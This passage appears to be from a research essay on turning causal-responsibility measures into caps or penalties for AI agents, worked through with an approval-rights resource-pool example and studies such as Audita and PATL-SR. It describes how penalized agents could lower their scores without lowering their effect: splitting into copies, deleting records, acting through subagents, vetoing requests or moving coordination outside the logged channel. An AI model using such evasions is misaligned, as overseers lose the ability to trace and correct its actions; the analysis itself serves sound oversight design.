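An auditor uses these measures after an outcome has occurred, to work out who caused it. An overseer could also apply them in advance, through a cap or a penalty. A cap would forbid any action for which the agent expects too high a degree of responsibility, and a penalty would reduce the agent's reward in proportion to that degree. Either way, the agent has to estimate its degree of responsibility before it knows what the others will do, and it has a reason to keep that degree low.

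*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) argues that an ethical artificial agent needs to attribute responsibility afterwards, so that it can repair harm, and to anticipate responsibility, so that it doesn't expose itself or others to blame and sanctions. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) gives an algorithm for penalizing agents for side effects. Each agent first plans its own task. If the combined plans would cause side effects above a set tolerance, the algorithm calculates each agent's blame in each state and uses that figure as the agent's penalty.

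### Approval rights that A has never used

Under AC1, an action can be a cause only if both the action and the outcome happened. Suppose an administrator has given A approval rights over the pool, so that A can release any number of units without asking H. A has never used these rights. B files a request, H releases 40 units, and 60 remain.

A releases P = 0 units on its own authority. No other value of P would have kept B's 40 units in the pool, so A has degree of responsibility 0 for the loss of at least 40 units. B and H each have degree 1. A's Shapley share of the release is also 0, because A adds nothing to any group. Here the measures correctly describe the influence each agent has exercised, but they don't measure the control it holds. They rank B above A, although B can only ask for units and A could empty the pool at any time.

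An auditor can detect A's control by asking about a different outcome, that the pool is not empty. That outcome occurred, and it would not have if A had released the last 60 units.

| Outcome | A, with unused approval rights | B, who asked | H, who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40 units left the pool | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The pool is not empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If A's rights required a second signature, from an agent that also has not signed, A's degree in the last row would be 1/2. If they required two such signatures besides A's, it would be 1/3. The degree can therefore be used in an inventory of who controls the pool, to show how many agents would have to act together to empty it.

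But it would make a bad penalty. A could lower its score in the last row by giving up its rights or by emptying the pool, since nobody is responsible for an outcome that did not occur. An auditor who takes normality into account might also not find A responsible, because a world in which A empties the pool is probably less normal than the actual one.

The overseer could instead treat A's acquisition of the rights as the outcome. If A asked for the rights and would not otherwise have received them, its request has a degree of responsibility of 1 for that outcome. If the administrator gives the rights to every new agent, A has degree 0, even though it has the same control over the pool.

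Unused power to block a release is easier to detect. If A held a veto and let B's request through, A's degree of responsibility for the release would be 1, because a veto would have prevented it. Parker and colleagues call this passive responsibility, which means allowing an outcome that one could have prevented.

### Calculating responsibility before acting

The degree of blame is already an expected degree of responsibility, but it applies to a particular action. A's expected degree for emptying the pool is 0 if it plans not to use its approval rights, and 1 if it plans to release everything. We could define A's control as the highest expected degree across all the actions open to it. This definition would cover more than one action, but it would no longer depend on what A does or is likely to do, so it would measure A's power rather than its responsibility.

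An overseer could also estimate how likely A is to use its rights. Suppose A has a 1 percent chance of emptying a full pool of 100 units this month, and an ordinary applicant has a 50 percent chance of obtaining 40 units. The expected loss is 1 unit from A and 20 from the applicant. These averages help with planning capacity, but a cap on A's influence should probably depend on the 100 units it could take. The 1 percent estimate is also little more than a guess if A has never used its rights.

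Parker and colleagues' theory doesn't use probabilities. An agent anticipates responsibility for an outcome if its plan would make it responsible in at least one possible situation, given some combination of the other agents' actions. Their example is two self-driving cars at a junction. If both move at once, they collide, and each is passively responsible because it could have waited. Neither is actively responsible, because neither car's plan guaranteed a collision regardless of what the other did.

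An agent provably always has a plan under which it could not be knowingly and actively responsible for a given outcome, so it can always meet a cap on that kind of responsibility. But such a cap would permit both cars to drive into the junction. A rule against passive responsibility is stricter and may be impossible to follow. If agents A and B have to choose different channels without communicating, A could turn out to be passively responsible for a clash whichever channel it chooses.

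Strict caution can also keep an agent from doing its task. A car that waits forever can't be responsible for a collision, but it is actively responsible for never crossing. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that counting only reasonably likely outcomes would be better, but their model can't express this. Even without probabilities, checking whether a plan could make an agent passively responsible is computationally hard (NP-complete).

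None of this detects A's unused approval rights. A plan that leaves them alone could never make A responsible for emptying the pool.

### Weighing reward against responsibility

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adds probabilities and rewards. In its model, all agents choose an action at the same time, and the combination of actions determines the probability of each next state. A strategy sets the probability of each action based only on the current state.

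An agent's responsibility for a bad outcome can be calculated by first giving every group of agents a value. A group's value is the lowest probability of the outcome that the agents outside the group could achieve if its members kept to their strategies. An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value, calculated from these group values.

In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If only the first had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.2, and if only the second had braked, 0.6. If both had braked, it would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The degrees are therefore

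- first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The degrees add up to 0.88, which is the part of the crash probability that the cars could have avoided. The first car has the higher degree because its brakes are more reliable, so its failure to use them made more difference. That is reasonable in an audit, but a penalty based on the degree would discourage better brakes, because the first car's degree would fall from 0.64 to 0.32 if its brakes were as unreliable as the second's.

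If both cars brake, each has degree 0, even if they skid and crash, because neither could have made a crash less likely. By the same calculation, if A empties the pool with probability p, its degree for emptying it is p. If A's strategy is never to use its approval rights, its degree is 0.

Mu and Najib also provide a formal logic, PATL-SR, in which an overseer can state requirements and check them against a model. It has three main operators:

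- The probability operator states that a group has a strategy that keeps an outcome's probability above or below a limit, whatever the others do.
- The reward operator states that a group has a strategy with an expected reward above or below a limit.
- The responsibility operator states that an agent's degree of responsibility, under given strategies, is above or below a limit.

The probability operator, which comes from an older logic, can detect standing control. A has a strategy that is certain to empty the pool whatever anyone else does, so the statement that A can empty it is true even if A never uses that strategy. An applicant who needs H's approval has no such strategy if the modeller treats H as an agent who may refuse. If the modeller instead treats H as part of the environment, approving 80 percent of requests, the applicant can ensure a release with probability 0.8. The operator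 therefore understates the influence of an agent that is good at persuading officers, unless the model includes how they are likely to respond.

Mu and Najib prove that their degrees satisfy efficiency and symmetry, as all Shapley values do. But an agent's degree can fall when we describe the outcome more broadly, even if the broader outcome was avoidable, contrary to what they claim. Suppose A and B both file requests. Each has degree 1/2 for the outcome "both file". The outcome "B files" is broader, since it includes every case in which both file, but A's degree for it is 0 and B's is 1. They assume in their proof that raising every group's value can't lower anyone's Shapley value, but a Shapley value depends on the differences between groups' values. An overseer who sets a penalty therefore has to choose the description of the outcome carefully.

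An agent that takes responsibility into account maximises

expected reward − λ × degree of responsibility,

where λ is a weight that sets the size of the penalty. Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own. The equilibrium they calculate for the two cars uses crash probabilities that contradict their earlier example, so the grant case is a better illustration. Suppose either A's or B's request is enough for a release, filing is worth 6 to the agent that files, and λ is 10.

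| A's choice | If B does not file | If B files |
|---|---|---|
| File | 6 − 10 × 1 = −4 | 6 − 10 × 1/2 = 1 |
| Do not file | 0 | 0 |

The same figures apply to B. If neither agent randomises, there are two equilibria, one in which neither files and one in which both do. The penalty deters an agent from acting alone, but not from acting together with another. A fixed penalty of 10 for anyone with contributive responsibility would remove the discount for acting together, because A would then lose 4 by filing, whether or not B filed.

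Checking a statement in the logic is in PSPACE, which means the memory required grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, although the time may grow exponentially. The older logic without responsibility has the same bound. Finding an equilibrium is also in PSPACE when the goal is to reach or avoid certain states. But the algorithm for computing an agent's degree of responsibility goes through every group of other agents, or about 537 million groups when there are 30 agents. Mu and Najib report no experiments or running times. The strategies they consider also have no memory, whereas language-model agents usually act on a long history of messages.

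### Lowering the score without lowering the effect

When a measure is used as a penalty, an agent gains from anything that lowers its score, even if its effect on the pool stays the same. The three main weak points are how the overseer counts agents, what the records contain, and whose causal model and beliefs determine the score.

| Weak point | More exposed | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| How agents are counted | degree of responsibility for each message; Shapley value for each copy | one variable for everything a party does; contributive responsibility |
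| What is recorded | any measure calculated from the log alone | the change in the pool itself; a range of scores when records are missing |
| Whose model is used | blame based on the agent's own beliefs; blameworthiness based on its own costs | a model, probabilities and costs that the overseer fixes in advance |

Copies of an agent can dilute its responsibility and planned retries can lower it, so it matters how both are counted. The revised rule of Triantafyllou and colleagues corrects for retries, but not for copies that the overseer counts as separate agents. Contributive responsibility does not shrink as agents are added, but it has no degrees.

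Records are harder to protect. Even if nobody logged the requests, the pool's level shows how many units are gone, but not who took them. An overseer could use that level to limit the total loss without limiting any particular agent.

The choice of model matters more for a penalty than for an audit. A planning agent has to use its own predictions of what other agents will do, and its penalty under Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is smaller if it expects another agent to take the units anyway. The overseer could reduce this problem by recalculating the penalty afterwards with an independent model. But the penalty would then depend partly on luck, because the agent's degree of responsibility would depend on what the others happened to do.

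### Subagents and side-effect penalties

Researchers who tried to penalise AI agents for their side effects had similar difficulties. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews penalties on changes in an agent's power. These penalties refer to the agent's own states and actions, so they can miss a subagent it creates. The review finds that this weakens penalties meant to stop an agent from gaining abilities, but not those meant to stop it from losing them. It treats subagents as one case of a broader problem, since an agent could also persuade a person to act for it.

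Degrees of responsibility handle delegation better than a penalty on power does, because delegating a request does not lower A's degree. But a penalty on power can apply as soon as A acquires approval rights, while A's degree of responsibility for a release stays at 0 until units leave the pool. If A's subagent acquires the rights and never uses them, both penalties may miss the acquisition. To catch it, the overseer would have to treat the acquisition as an outcome and ask whether A caused it.

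Another approach is to penalise changes in the world, whoever makes them. *Low impact agency* notes that creating a subagent then makes no difference. The penalty needs a baseline, however, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that the choice can produce unwanted behaviour:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the agent also pays for changes it did not cause, so it has a reason to interfere with them.
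- If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent may undo its own useful work. In one test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt and then puts it back.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) found interference in a simulated world where new patterns kept appearing. Penalizing the agent for departing from the starting state led it to destroy the new patterns, so it was less safe in this respect than without the penalty.

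A penalty for any fall below 100 units would similarly give A a reason to block B's legitimate requests. A penalty on A's degree of responsibility avoids this if A has no power over B's requests. But if A can veto them, its degree of responsibility is 1 for every release it lets through, and it can escape the penalty by vetoing them all. The overseer could prevent this by penalising omissions only where A had a duty to act.

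### What Audita's theorems guarantee

Du and Chen take this approach in Audita, where a finding of culpability requires both causation and a breach of a registered duty. They prove several results about attempts to manipulate its findings, even when the dishonest agents have valid signing keys and work together:

- Causal involvement can be manufactured. Dishonest agents can make an agent that followed every rule a genuine cause of harm. In 600 simulated incidents, the innocent agent's degree rose to 1 every time.
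- A finding of breach cannot be manufactured against a compliant agent. Each duty must depend only on the agent's own verified messages, any required actions it omitted and the inputs it acted on, so other agents' accusations have no effect. Audita did not find the innocent agent culpable in any of the 600 incidents.
- Shifting blame leaves evidence. If dishonest agents raise a compliant agent's degree by departing from their declared standard of conduct, Audita can identify a smallest set of departures that accounts for the increase.
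- Deleting records produces uncertainty, not innocence. Suppose the verified evidence shows that an agent's degree is at least r. A deletion can lower the bottom of its range, but the top stays at r or above, and Audita reports which messages are missing and who wrote them.

In 450 tests of deletion, the wider range always contained the true degree. When Du and Chen added forged messages, Audita's findings from the signed record did not change, but the same analysis of an unsigned copy produced a false finding against an innocent agent in all 450 tests.

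These results support penalising agents for breaches that caused harm, rather than for causal involvement alone. Otherwise, dishonest agents could get another agent penalised even if it had followed every rule. But if no duty restricts A's approval rights, A could empty the pool without being penalised.

Missing records also complicate a penalty. Basing each agent's penalty on the top of its range would reduce the benefit of deleting evidence, but deletions can also widen the range of an innocent agent whose own messages are all intact. One agent could therefore raise another's penalty by deleting records.

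The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Auditors can rerun the system exactly, which hosted models may not allow.
- Nobody steals a signing key.
- All influence between agents passes through the recorded channel.

The last assumption is the most important for agents that work through people and institutions. A conversation with H outside the channel leaves no message to sign, and neither does a change to a shared environment that another agent later reacts to. Audita can therefore clear an agent only on the recorded evidence.

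Du and Chen measured the effect of breaking this assumption by moving 31 percent of the agents' coordination out of the channel. Audita then missed 0.157 of the responsibility, but it did not assign too much to any agent in 1,200 simulated cases. It could miss more if agents were penalized for their recorded influence. Du and Chen chose the 31 percent themselves, whereas a penalized agent would have a reason to move whatever would add most to its penalty.
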